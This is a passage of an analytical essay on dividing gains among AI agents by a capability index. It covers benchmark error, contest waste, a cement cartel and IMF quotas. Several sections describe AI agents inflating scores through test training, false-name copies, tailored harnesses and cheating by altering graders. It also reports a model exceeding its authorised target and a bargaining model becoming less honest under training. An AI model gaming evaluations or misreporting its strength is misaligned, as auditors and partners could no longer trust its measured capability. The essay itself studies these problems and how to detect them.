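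Errors that affect some members more than others do not cancel out. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If two members had equal measured horizons, and the correction raised one by 28 percent and the other by 47 percent, their split would change from 50–50 to 47–53.

Equal multiples of time may not represent equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI models and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An index proportional to the horizon would multiply a member's score by ten in both cases.

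An index can change even when the agents it measures stay the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models with new tasks and new software, and their horizons changed somewhat, mostly within the old error bars. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical method. Under a deal that based shares on this index, each revision would have transferred points between members, so the members need to agree beforehand whether a correction changes past shares or only future ones.

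The choice of 50 percent reliability also affects the shares. Suppose one agent has a horizon of 17 hours at 50 percent reliability and 3.4 hours at 80 percent, while a rival, whose success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer, has horizons of 11.3 and 3.7 hours. Shares proportional to these horizons would give the first agent 60 percent of the power at the lower standard but 48 percent at the higher one. Nguyen and Fithian report that a version of the method with the same b for every agent predicts results better than METR's original on 11 of 12 measures. Under that version, the reliability level would not affect proportional shares, because the ratio between two agents' horizons would be the same at every level.

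A much larger gap separates benchmark tasks from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the two companies' figures are comparable, agents equal at real work would split the points 55–45 on these estimates. Even a huge overestimate shifts a member's share by only a few points if its rivals are overestimated by almost as much.

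### Arguing over weights

Members can also agree on every score and still disagree about how to combine them. Suppose A, B and C take two tests, one with a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML, and one with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the first test | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Score on the second test | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Share, with equal weights | 36.4 | 36.4 | 27.3 |
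| Share, with weights proportional to slope | 31.4 | 39.6 | 29.0 |

Equal weights are simple and require no estimates that the agents could dispute. Weighting by slope has statistical support, because a steep test better separates agents of similar ability. If the weights switch from equal to slope-based, A loses 5 points in every period, almost as much as it lost by hiding ten units of strength in the first example, even though nobody has misreported anything. A will therefore argue for equal weights, while B and C will argue for weighting by slope. The choice of tests also affects the weights, since adding a second test much like the first would make A's strong subject count for more.

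Britain and the United States accepted that their navies should be equal, but a conference in Geneva collapsed in 1927 over how to apply that to cruisers. The United States wanted large ships with 8-inch guns because it had few overseas bases, while Britain wanted many smaller ships with 6-inch guns to protect its long trade routes. In April 1929 the American delegate Hugh Gibson proposed a formula, which became known as the *yardstick*, for converting different ships into equivalent tonnage according to their displacement, age and gun calibre.

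The two governments never agreed on a general formula. By the autumn of 1929, the Americans wanted 21 heavy cruisers and the British thought 18 were enough. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 instead put cruisers into two classes by gun size, with a separate limit for each. The United States got 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 143,500 of light ones, and Britain got 146,800 and 192,200.

The treaty kept one exchange rate. The United States could swap each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If it swapped all three, its total would come to 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's. The negotiators seem to have chosen the rate to make the totals equal, since a study of the ships' fighting power would probably not have produced exactly that number. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

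AI agents could copy the treaty and divide each kind of resource according to its own index. But if A, B and C put 50 points in a pot for each test, A gets 36.0 points in all, B 36.6 and C 27.4, which is nearly the same as with equal weights, because the sizes of the pots act as weights. Separate pots help most when the members want different things and don't need to compare them.

The members could also fix the weights before they know which tests they will do well on, so that each has less reason to favour one formula over another. This is harder to do once they have track records. A member that can choose what to train on will also train for the tests with the most weight.

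### Whether capability predicts what an agent can secure

Political scientists can check such an index against a long record of conflicts. Their standard measure averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The *capability ratio* divides one state's score by the sum of both states' scores, as a proportional deal between two members would. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes between states ended. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it predicted the outcomes about ten times as well.

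The data therefore contained useful information that the equal weights left out. However, states that know they would lose often give in before a dispute starts, and those cases are missing from the record. The ratio may therefore not be as poor a predictor for all pairs of states as it is for the disputes that do occur. AI agents have no record of past conflicts from which to learn better weights, and the members would find a machine-learned formula hard to check by hand.

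Negotiation experiments offer a partial substitute. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, covers more than 5,000 games in which groups of up to ten language models, drawn from more than 30, divided items, bargained over treaties or allocated a shared budget. The researchers measured capability by a model's Elo rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and by how much reasoning the model could do before it replied. More capable models increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker ones. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Gaps in capability had a steadier effect in treaty bargaining than in the other two games.

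Extra reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining results, so an index based on the computing power agents spend on thinking would have been a worse measure of bargaining ability than the Elo rating.

These games test bargaining skill, but a member's bargaining power depends on what it could get if the talks failed. An agent could negotiate brilliantly and still have no hardware to fall back on. The results are more relevant to how the members write the formula, because a skilled negotiator may win favourable weights before anyone measures anything. Weaker bargainers would then do better with a simple rule they can check than with a complicated one they have to negotiate.

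In another set of experiments, knowing more about the other side did not help the models. In *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller haggled over goods such as rice for up to six rounds. Each had a private limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. In some trials one side also knew the other's limit, which in theory should have let it take most of the gain. The informed side's average share was only 28 to 42 percent across the five models tested.

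The uninformed side tended to open with an extreme demand, which went beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of trials. The informed side opened more moderately and conceded more. It also misled its opponent about its own limit but did not get a better price. Because the same model played both roles, the experiment isolates the effect of information and cannot show whether a stronger model beats a weaker one. Training might well remove the informed side's weakness. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its own profit, it got better deals and became less honest. For now, an index that counted information about rivals as strength would overstate what the models can do with it.

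### Copies and false names

Suppose three members, A, B and C, have equal test scores and get 33.3 points each. A then registers a copy of itself as a fourth member. All four have the same score, so each gets 25 points and A holds 50 in total. If A has no more hardware than before, the original and the copy each run at half speed, but a test without a tight time limit will not show this. The time horizon will not show it either because, as Nguyen and Fithian note, the calculation ignores how long the AI takes. An index that measured only the best single agent in each member would have the opposite flaw, because a member that doubled its hardware and ran twice as many agents would be stronger but get the same reading.

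Computer scientists have studied the same trick in weighted voting, where it is called *false-name manipulation*. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) examines what happens when a voter splits its weight between several identities. One of its two measures of power is the Shapley–Shubik index, the chance that a voter turns a losing group into a winning one when voters join in random order.

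Suppose A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 votes, and a decision needs all 100. Each then has a third of the power, because whoever joins last is decisive. If A splits into two voters with 25 votes each, each of the four voters has a quarter of the power. A controls two of them, so its power rises from a third to a half with the same 50 votes. With n voters, a split in two can multiply power by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.5 here and approaches 2 as n grows.

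Splitting can also reduce an agent's power. If a decision needs more than 50 votes, A starts with two-thirds of the power, since nobody can win without it. After the split, B can win with either half of A, and A's two halves together have only half the power. Aziz and colleagues prove that checking whether a profitable split exists is computationally hard in general, but this gives a small group little protection, because with three members an agent can try the possibilities.

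If shares are proportional to a quantity that adds up, such as votes or chips, a member that splits in two keeps the same total share. Test scores rarely add up that way. Suppose a member's score is the square root of its computing power, and two members with 100 units each score 10 and get 50 points each. If one splits into halves of 50 units, each half scores 7.1, and the halves together get 58.6 points. If scores rose faster than computing power, members would gain by merging.

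An auditor could prevent this by testing everything a member controls as one unit, with all its hardware running at once. But that requires knowing which agents belong together, and a member that registers copies under false names will try to hide that they are connected. Adding up the copies' time horizons would not work. As METR points out, solving a thousand one-hour problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, and an agent that can do it may still be unable to complete a thousand-hour project.

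A better measure might be the number of tasks of each length that a member can finish in a week with all its hardware. Two copies sharing that hardware would each finish about half as many, so their combined total would be roughly the same as the original's. The members could still tell from the separate counts for long tasks which of them could do difficult work. They would then have to agree how many one-hour tasks are worth one forty-hour task, as the two navies had to decide how many tons of light cruiser were worth one heavy cruiser.

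## Turning a measurement into shares

Even if an auditor could measure every member's strength perfectly, so that nobody could gain by lying, the index would still change what members do. Each unit of strength would bring a member part of the joint gains, so members would build strength they would not otherwise want.

### How much members spend to raise their shares

Economists call this kind of rivalry a *contest*. Each contestant spends resources, and its chance of winning a prize depends on how its spending compares with everyone else's. Corchón notes in the survey *The theory of contests* that the same formula can describe a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning it; the theory therefore applies to proportional shares.

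Let n members divide a prize V in proportion to their strength, and let each unit of strength cost c. If a member has strength x and all the members' strengths add up to X, it keeps

V·x/X − c·x

A member gains V(X − x)/X² from one more unit of strength, and it keeps building until that gain equals c. If the n members are equal, each has X/n, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(nX) = c. Their total spending, cX, is therefore V(n − 1)/n. Two members together spend half the prize, three spend two thirds and ten spend 90 percent.

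With 100 points and three members, each member spends 22.2 points and receives 33.3, for a net gain of 11.1. If they split the points evenly and nobody built anything, each would keep the full 33.3, but if only one member stopped building, it would get nothing. Lowering the cost of strength, c, doesn't help, because c drops out of the answer. If chips fall to half the price, the members buy twice as many.

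Unequal members waste slightly less than equal ones. This contest would produce the strengths of 50, 30 and 20 in the earlier example if A had to spend 0.5 points on each unit of strength, B 0.7 and C 0.8. By Corchón's formulas, A then spends 25 points, B 21 and C 16, or 62 in all. That leaves A with 25 points, B with 9 and C with 4.

The result depends on a constant cost per unit. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) had pairs of people compete for 100 units of laboratory money, with costs that rose with the square of effort. In theory each person should have spent about 12 units, so that the pair wasted a quarter of the prize instead of the half expected with a constant cost. People typically spent more than this, but they spent less when the formula set their shares of the prize than when it set their chances of winning all of it.

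Other conditions increase the waste. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that three contestants together spend 79 percent of the prize's value when they move in turn and see what the earlier ones spent, compared with 67 percent when they move simultaneously. An auditor should therefore publish all the readings at once. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that contestants who overrate the effect of their own effort can together spend more than the prize is worth, although very high overconfidence lowers spending.

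When strength has other uses, the total loss shrinks only if the members would have built much of that strength anyway, because the index then rewards them for something they already wanted. A member that builds a data centre to raise its reading can also use it to design drugs, and whatever it earns that way offsets part of the loss. But the members will respond by building more. Suppose each unit of strength takes 1 point to build and earns back 0.5 elsewhere. The net loss per unit is then 0.5, so three equal members build 133 units instead of 67 and still lose 67 points in total.

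### The Norwegian cement cartel

Norway's cement makers ran a legal cartel with almost exactly this rule. *On the Workings of a Cartel* (Röller and Steen 2005) reconstructs how the rule affected them. In the early 1920s the industry could make nearly twice as much cement as the country used, and a price war followed. The southern firms set up a joint sales office in 1923. A takeover in 1927 left three firms in all, and the northern firm joined the office in 1928.

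The sales office decided how much cement to sell in Norway and gave each firm a quota equal to its share of the industry's total capacity. It did not limit capacity. The firms exported any cement they could not sell at home and received the world price for it.

This index was easy to measure. Firms could store very little cement and ran their kilns at full capacity, so their output showed their strength. They also kept strictly to the quotas. In 1964 one firm delivered 54,000 tonnes to a second firm's Norwegian customers, because the second had a better port and could export more easily. The first firm then compensated the exporter at the ordinary export price. Röller and Steen think cheating was unlikely to be a problem.

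From 1955 to 1968, production rose by 150 percent and Norwegian consumption by only 50 percent. In 1968 the firms exported about 828,000 tonnes, almost as much as the country had produced in 1955, and sold it for less than it cost to make.

Röller and Steen had no direct figures for the full cost of a tonne, including the kiln, so they inferred it from the quota rule. A firm that adds a tonne of capacity can sell the extra tonne abroad at the world price, R. The new capacity also raises its quota, which lets it move some sales from the world price to the higher home price, P. If the firm has a share s of total capacity and the industry sells a fraction h of its output at home, the larger quota is worth (1 − s)·h·(P − R). The firm keeps building until the cost of a tonne, c, equals the two gains together:

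c = R + (1 − s)·h·(P − R)

Suppose three equal cement firms sell 60 percent of their output at home for 500 kroner a tonne and export the rest for 300. They will keep adding capacity until a tonne costs them 380 kroner, and lose 80 on every tonne they export. Averaged over all their output, the higher home price brings in an extra 120 kroner a tonne, and the firms give up 80 of that by overbuilding, which is the two-thirds result for three equal members.

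The formula assumes that firms built capacity to gain quotas, so its results cannot be evidence that they did. Röller and Steen therefore compared its cost estimates with the firms' recorded spending on wages, fuel and materials, and found a correlation of 0.96. That figure overstates the match because both series fell over the period, but their yearly changes still had a correlation of 0.59.

Röller and Steen also considered two other explanations for the extra kilns. One was that the firms had overestimated how much cement Norwegians would buy. But in 1957 one of the two big southern firms forecast consumption of 1.35 million tonnes for 1967, and the actual figure was 1.358 million. The other was that the firms wanted to deter new competitors. Röller and Steen reply that cement makers elsewhere in Europe had the same motive and expanded much later. This is weaker evidence than the forecast,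 since conditions in those countries may have differed. Steen and Sørgard, in *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market*, used a different statistical method on data from 1927 to 1982 and also concluded that the firms had overbuilt to get larger quotas.

The timing fits too, at least after the war. Because of shortages, the government rationed imported machinery until the mid-1950s, so firms needed permission to expand. Capacity grew rapidly once the rationing ended. The 1930s are harder to explain, because capacity already determined quotas, yet exports fell from more than half of production to about a tenth. Perhaps the firms still had so many spare kilns from the 1920s that they saw little point in building more.

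In 1968 the three firms merged, and during the 1970s the new company, Norcem, closed the excess capacity. Röller and Steen suggest that the firms had not merged sooner because a seven-year agreement bound them until 31 December 1968. No effective merger control prevented them from merging. Röller and Steen estimate that the merger was worth 48 million kroner to the firms in 1968, at 1985 prices, and cost Norwegian consumers 37 million.

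Even so, the quota rule was better for the firms than no deal, since open competition would have cost them 107 million kroner in the same year. An index can cause a lot of waste without breaking the deal, because its members may still be better off than they would be without it.

Röller and Steen mention similar races elsewhere. German cartels of the 1920s and 1930s set quotas by capacity, and their members hurried to build more. Japanese cartels did the same in the 1950s and 1960s and ended up with excess capacity in many industries. Oil producers have also tied their quotas to capacity.

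### Paying less for strength

The members can slow the race by letting strength decide fewer of the points. If strength decides only 30 of the 100 points and the members split the other 70 equally, they compete for only 30, and three equal members waste 20 points instead of 67.

The strongest member loses out under this arrangement. In the example, A has half the total strength but gets only 38.3 points, made up of 15 indexed points and 23.3 of the others. B gets 32.3 and C gets 29.3. A is 11.7 points short of its strength share and may leave, unless it would lose more than that in a conflict.

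Yet A also gains when the members compete less to build strength. At the unit costs given earlier, it would spend 7.5 points on strength instead of 25, and keep 30.8 points instead of 25. Before anyone has built anything, all three members should prefer the partial index. But the rule is harder to keep than to agree on, because once A has built its strength, it can't recover what it spent and will compare its 38.3 points with what it could win with half the total strength.

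*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion without an index. In its model, two agents dispute a piece of land and can put their labour into weapons or production. They know in advance which rule will divide the land. One rule gives each agent what it could expect from a fight plus half of what the two save by not fighting. Another makes each agent give up the same amount from the best outcome it could hope for, so a stronger threat raises an agent's payoff only indirectly.

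If the agents are alike, they arm less under the equal-sacrifice rule, and both end up better off. If they are very different, or the land matters little, no rule is best for both. A's objection to the partial index is an example. The agents also arm to improve their prospects in a fight, which no division rule fully prevents, so the true waste under a partial index may exceed 20 points. A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, finds that some rules can keep the peace without any arming if the two sides gain enough from trading with each other. If those gains are small, the sides arm under every rule in the paper.

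An equal part also rewards false names. A gains 11.7 points if it registers a copy of itself as a fourth member.

The members could instead divide the 70 points according to their strengths when they sign. A then starts with the full 50 points, and a copy it registers later gets nothing from the fixed part. But the rule only partly reflects growth. If B doubles its strength from 30 to 60, it has 46.2 percent of the total strength but gets only 34.8 points.

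The table compares these rules with a more gradual one, where shares follow the square root of strength. By Corchón's formula, this rule wastes half as much as full indexing. But members would gain by splitting, as with the square-root scores discussed earlier.

| Rule | Points wasted by three equal members | A's share at signing | B's share after doubling its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points indexed | 67 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
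| Square root of strength | 33 | 41.5 | 40.2 |
| 30 indexed, 70 split equally | 20 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| 30 indexed, 70 fixed at signing | 20 | 50.0 | 34.8 |
| All 100 fixed at signing | 0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

The waste figures for the last two rules leave out any race to build up strength before signing. A fixed part that gives 70 points in every period is worth 700 today if each period counts for 0.9 of the one before, so members who expect a deal have a strong incentive to race. They could avoid this by basing the fixed part on their strengths at a date before the talks began, if good enough records exist.

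Basing shares on past strength is a compromise between fixing them and basing them on current strength. If all 100 points follow the strengths of five periods ago, a unit of strength brings its reward five periods late, when the reward is worth only 59 percent as much. Three equal members then waste about 39 points per period. A member that grows quickly has to accept a share that is too small for its strength for five periods.

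Members can also cap the strength that counts. Suppose each unit of strength uses up 1 point and the auditor ignores anything above 10 units. Three equal members each stop at 10, waste 30 points in total and still get 33.3 points each. When members are unequal, a cap favours the weaker ones. A cap of 30, for example, cuts A's share from 50 to 37.5. Limiting how much strength members can build would go further, as Norway's rationing of machinery seems to have done. But Röller and Steen cite research finding that even open cartels have great difficulty agreeing on capacity.

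A merger ends the race completely, as it did in Norway. But its weights are final, so members have even more reason to build beforehand than they do with a fixed part.

### Dues that rise with the index

All these remedies reduce the reward for strength. The members can also make each member's dues rise with the same measurement that sets its share. A member that exaggerated its strength would then get a larger share but also owe higher dues. Economists call these *countervailing incentives*, because the member has one reason to overstate its strength and another to understate it.

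The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, uses a single number, the *quota*, in this way. According to the IMF's guiding principles (IMF, 2026), a country's quota sets how much it must contribute, guides how much it can borrow, and determines its share of newly issued reserve assets and most of its voting power. Each country also gets the same number of basic votes, so its votes are only partly indexed to its quota. When the IMF raises quotas, a member gets its extra votes only once it pays for its increase.

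The same principles call for quotas that better reflect countries' positions in the world economy, without changing any member's share too much in a single review. Reviews must happen at least every five years. This system resembles a delayed index, and the delay can be long. The current formula dates from 2008, and members disagree about whether it still meets its own standards.

The contributions do not seem to deter countries from wanting larger quotas. According to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026), the IMF is exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wants protection for small members. Countries apparently value votes and access to loans more than they mind the dues.

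Higher dues could cancel the motive to exaggerate, but the right rate differs from member to member. In the example, the readings add up to 100, so claiming one more point raises a member's share by about 1 point times the fraction of the total it does not already hold. The increase is about 0.5 points for A, 0.7 for B and 0.8 for C. The table shows what each would gain by overstating its strength by one point at different rates of dues.

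| Dues per point of strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |

At a rate of 0.7, B has no reason to misreport, but C still gains by exaggerating, and A gains 0.2 points for each point of strength it hides. No single rate removes the incentive to misreport for all three, because a rate that stops the smallest member from inflating its reading gives the larger ones a reason to understate theirs.

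Rates this high would also defeat the purpose of the index. Dues of 0.7 on 100 points of strength come to 70 points, far more than the members are likely to need for common costs, so they would have to return most of it. Suppose they return all of it, splitting each member's dues equally between the other two so that no member gets back its own dues and the incentive stays intact. A, the strongest member, then ends up with 32.5 points, less than B's 33.5 or C's 34.

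Setting a separate dues rate for each member runs into a similar problem. A member would lose every motive to lie only if its dues rose by exactly as much as its share at every possible reading. Its net share would then be the same whatever it claimed, and Fey and Ramsay found that unverified claims can support no more than this kind of fixed split.

Moderate dues are still useful alongside an audit. At a rate of 0.4, nobody gains by hiding strength, and the reward for a false point falls by half for C and by four fifths for A. The dues also discourage members from building strength they do not need, since members owe the same dues on a real point as on a false one.

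## Checking for inflated strength

Dues alone will not stop every member from exaggerating its strength, so the auditor also has to catch inflated scores. A member can inflate its score in seven main ways.

| How a member inflates its score | How it shows | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| It trains on the test | Its score drops on new tasks | Fresh secret tasks |
| It enters many versions and reports the best | The winner scores lower when it repeats the test | One registered entry |
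| It uses a set-up made for the test | The advantage disappears on other kinds of task | The same rules on set-ups for everyone |
| It uses extra computing power | It spends far more per task than in its daily work | A fixed budget |
| It gets outside help | Its score drops when the auditor cuts its connections | No network access |
| It cheats on the task | The record of its actions shows how it got the answer | Review of transcripts |
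| It tests one model and fields another | Its daily work falls short of its score | Proof that the tested model is the one in use |

### Training on the test

An agent trained on a test's questions can answer them correctly without being able to solve similar problems. This is *contamination*, and its clearest sign is a score that drops when the questions change. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as a typical human player. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the published games and 7.8 percent on games the organisers keep private.

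Such a gap does not prove that an agent's strength is inflated, because the published games may be easier. An auditor can check by giving both sets of games to people, or to an agent older than the test. If their scores show the same gap, the difference in difficulty explains it.

The usual remedy is to test on new, secret tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier round of the competition, says the organisers report top scores only for tasks they keep partly or wholly private. The auditor needs human testers to check that new tasks are as hard as the old ones. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before launch and earned about $12.78 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the hidden set had 55 games when the foundation tested Claude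 Opus 4.8. At the same rate, having ten people try each of 55 new games would cost about $7,000 before completion bonuses. Designing the games would cost extra, but the checking would cost much less than a single run of GPT-6 Astra, which cost $26,000.

The auditor also cannot safely give the same secret task twice to a member that runs on its own hardware, because that member sees every task it attempts.

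Fresh tasks also don't stop a member from practising the type of task the auditor uses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 percent on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. NVIDIA's general-purpose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9 percent on that test, according to ARC Prize. An index built on those puzzles alone would rank the small model far above the general one. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent on ARC-AGI-3, about two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol had set the record at 8 percent. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that independent tests suggested narrower gains and that targeted training was a plausible cause of the jump. Combining many kinds of test in the index limits how much a member can gain from such practice.

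### Picking the best of many entries

Scores depend partly on luck, which a member can exploit by entering several versions of its agent. Suppose ten versions are equally good and their scores vary independently around the true value in a bell curve. The best score then has an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard deviations too high, because a single score falls below that level 93.3 percent of the time, and 0.933 to the tenth power is about one half. On average, the best score is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two versions, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred, so each added version helps less than the one before.

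If two members both have a true score of 50 and the standard deviation is 4, the one that enters ten versions can expect a best score of 56.2. Its share rises from 50 to 52.9 points, which is enough to break the deal if its rival would lose only 2 points by fighting.

Some of the excess may be real, because if the versions differ in ability, picking the highest scorer also tends to pick a better agent. When luck and real differences each account for half the variance in scores, half the excess is real, provided the member then uses that version.

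*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented this kind of selection on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. The site let a few companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries in the period the paper covers. The site's rating formula assumes an unbiased sample of results, so the selection pushed ratings up. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Under the Elo formula, a lead of that size makes one of two equal agents appear to have a 64 percent chance of beating the other. Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site and found that entering several versions could bring an advantage even when the models were identical.

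They also found that the site showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. The makers of closed models therefore collected more data on what voters liked, which they could use in training. In October 2026, after the models studied had been superseded, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cited the same findings and concluded that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model does long and consequential work.

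Selecting the best result for each task inflates a score even more. An agent that has a 70 percent chance of winning each game scores 70 on average, but 91 if it can replay each lost game once and keep the better result. Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a similar rule in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They used a different model or a higher setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, kept the better score, and reached 99 percent with two Claude models. Because they disclosed the rule, readers can allow for it.

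Companies also choose which tests to report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observes that OpenAI chose the charts for its GPT-6.2 launch partly to flatter its models, as companies always do. Agreeing on a fixed list of tests would prevent members from doing this.

To deal with multiple versions, the auditor can require each member to register a single entry before the test begins. One unlucky run could then lower a member's score, so the auditor should run the entry several times and average the results. In the example, ten runs would cut the standard deviation from 4 to 1.3 but cost ten times as much. The auditor could instead let members try out as many versions as they like and then test the one each member chooses on new tasks, since luck in the trials does not carry over. Neither method works against false names, because a member can enter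 its versions as separate members.

### A set-up made for one entrant

A model's test score can depend on the *harness*, the software that passes it each task, stores its notes and determines how much of its past work it can still see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, as its own products do. The score on the published games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

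ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without special settings keeps comparisons fair. But The Decoder pointed to a dispute over whether that approach was neutral, since it may have used an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface had.

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a standard set-up and in one adapted to OpenAI's models, and promised to publish both kinds of result in future. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in the adapted one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the higher score, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gave the critics' view in its title. The set-up affected the score much more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapted set-up, compared with 35.2 percent in the standard one.

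A little of the 99.9 was probably luck. ARC Prize tried six levels of reasoning, and the adapted scores across those levels averaged 98.3. The best score came from the third-highest level, although more reasoning should, if anything, have raised the score.

By November the two leading models were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal reports that Astra scored 100 percent with an adapted set-up and 70.3 percent with the standard one, and that Fable scored 81.2 percent with the standard one. ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.7 percent for Fable, which probably comes from an adapted set-up because it is so far above Fable's standard score. If these two models were in a deal with proportional shares, the choice of set-up would decide which got the larger share.

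| Set-ups | Astra's score | Fable's score | Astra's share | Fable's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for both | 70.3 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 53.6 |
| Adapted for Astra only | 100 | 81.2 | 55.2 | 44.8 |
| Highest listed score for each | 100 | 97.7 | 50.6 | 49.4 |

Astra gains almost 9 points if it alone uses an adapted set-up, which is more than B gained by overstating its strength by ten units in the first example. The choice of set-up would matter even more for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8 percent in the standard set-up and 97.5 percent in an adapted one. As a third member, it would get 24.7 points if all three used the standard set-up and 33.0 if each used its best.

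Both scores in the last case are close to the test's maximum, so the even split does not show that the members are equally strong. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that its harness raised the older Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent.

OpenAI's argument for testing models as people use them is stronger for a power-sharing deal than for a scientific comparison. In a conflict, a member would use its best software, so a test without that software would understate its bargaining power. The index should therefore allow adapted software, on the same terms for everyone. Each member could register its software before the auditor reveals the tasks. The auditor could then run it on several unrelated kinds of task, so that software that helps with only one kind would add little to a member's score. This takes more work than a common standard, and it favours members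 with the engineers to write good software. It also misses tricks that work on every kind of task the auditor uses but on little else.

### Computing power and outside help

A member with more hardware really is stronger, so extra computing power inflates its score only if the member could not sustain that level of use. For example, a member that normally runs a hundred agents could give all its chips to one of them on the day of the test. The auditor can prevent this by setting a computing budget for each task that matches what the member could supply if all its agents were working.

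Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 testing limit while scoring just 1.5 percent, and ARC Prize then announced a hard cap on the cost of each game. Higher spending does not always raise a score. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $26,000, while the run with no reasoning cost almost $50,000 and scored little more than half as much. A total cap of $30,000 would have cut short every run except the best one.

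The ARC Prize competition gives every entrant the same hardware, with no internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model onto the permitted hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. With nine hours on one graphics card, the entry scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. That is above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though Frieder built the software for the competition and the two results may not cover the same games.

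Testing on identical hardware makes scores easy to compare, but the test then partly measures skill at compressing models, which a member with its own data centre does not need. It also does not account for computing power that a member used before the test. Frieder's entry, for instance, had weights already trained on recordings of earlier attempts.

Cutting off network access during the test stops an agent from consulting a stronger model, a person or an answer key. But it also makes agents that normally rely on web searches or remote tools look weaker than they are. It cannot prevent help that an agent received earlier, such as training on a rival's answers.

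### Cheating on the task

An agent can also cheat without its owner wanting it to, for example by changing the program that grades it or by finding and copying the expected answers. The effect on its share depends on how often the cheating succeeds.

Suppose an agent can honestly solve a fraction s of the tasks and cheats successfully on a fraction q of the others. Its score is then s + q(1 − s). If two members can each solve half the tasks honestly, and one cheats successfully on 60 percent of the rest, the cheater scores 80 percent and gets 61.5 of the 100 points if the auditor notices nothing. If it cheated successfully on 1 percent of the rest, it would score 50.5 percent and get 50.2 points. Some cheating is also hard to define. Mowshowitz warns that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A model could well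 exploit patterns the grader rates highly without tampering with the grading program.

This kind of misbehaviour can become much rarer from one model to the next. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An auditor therefore has to measure cheating again for each model instead of reusing an old correction.

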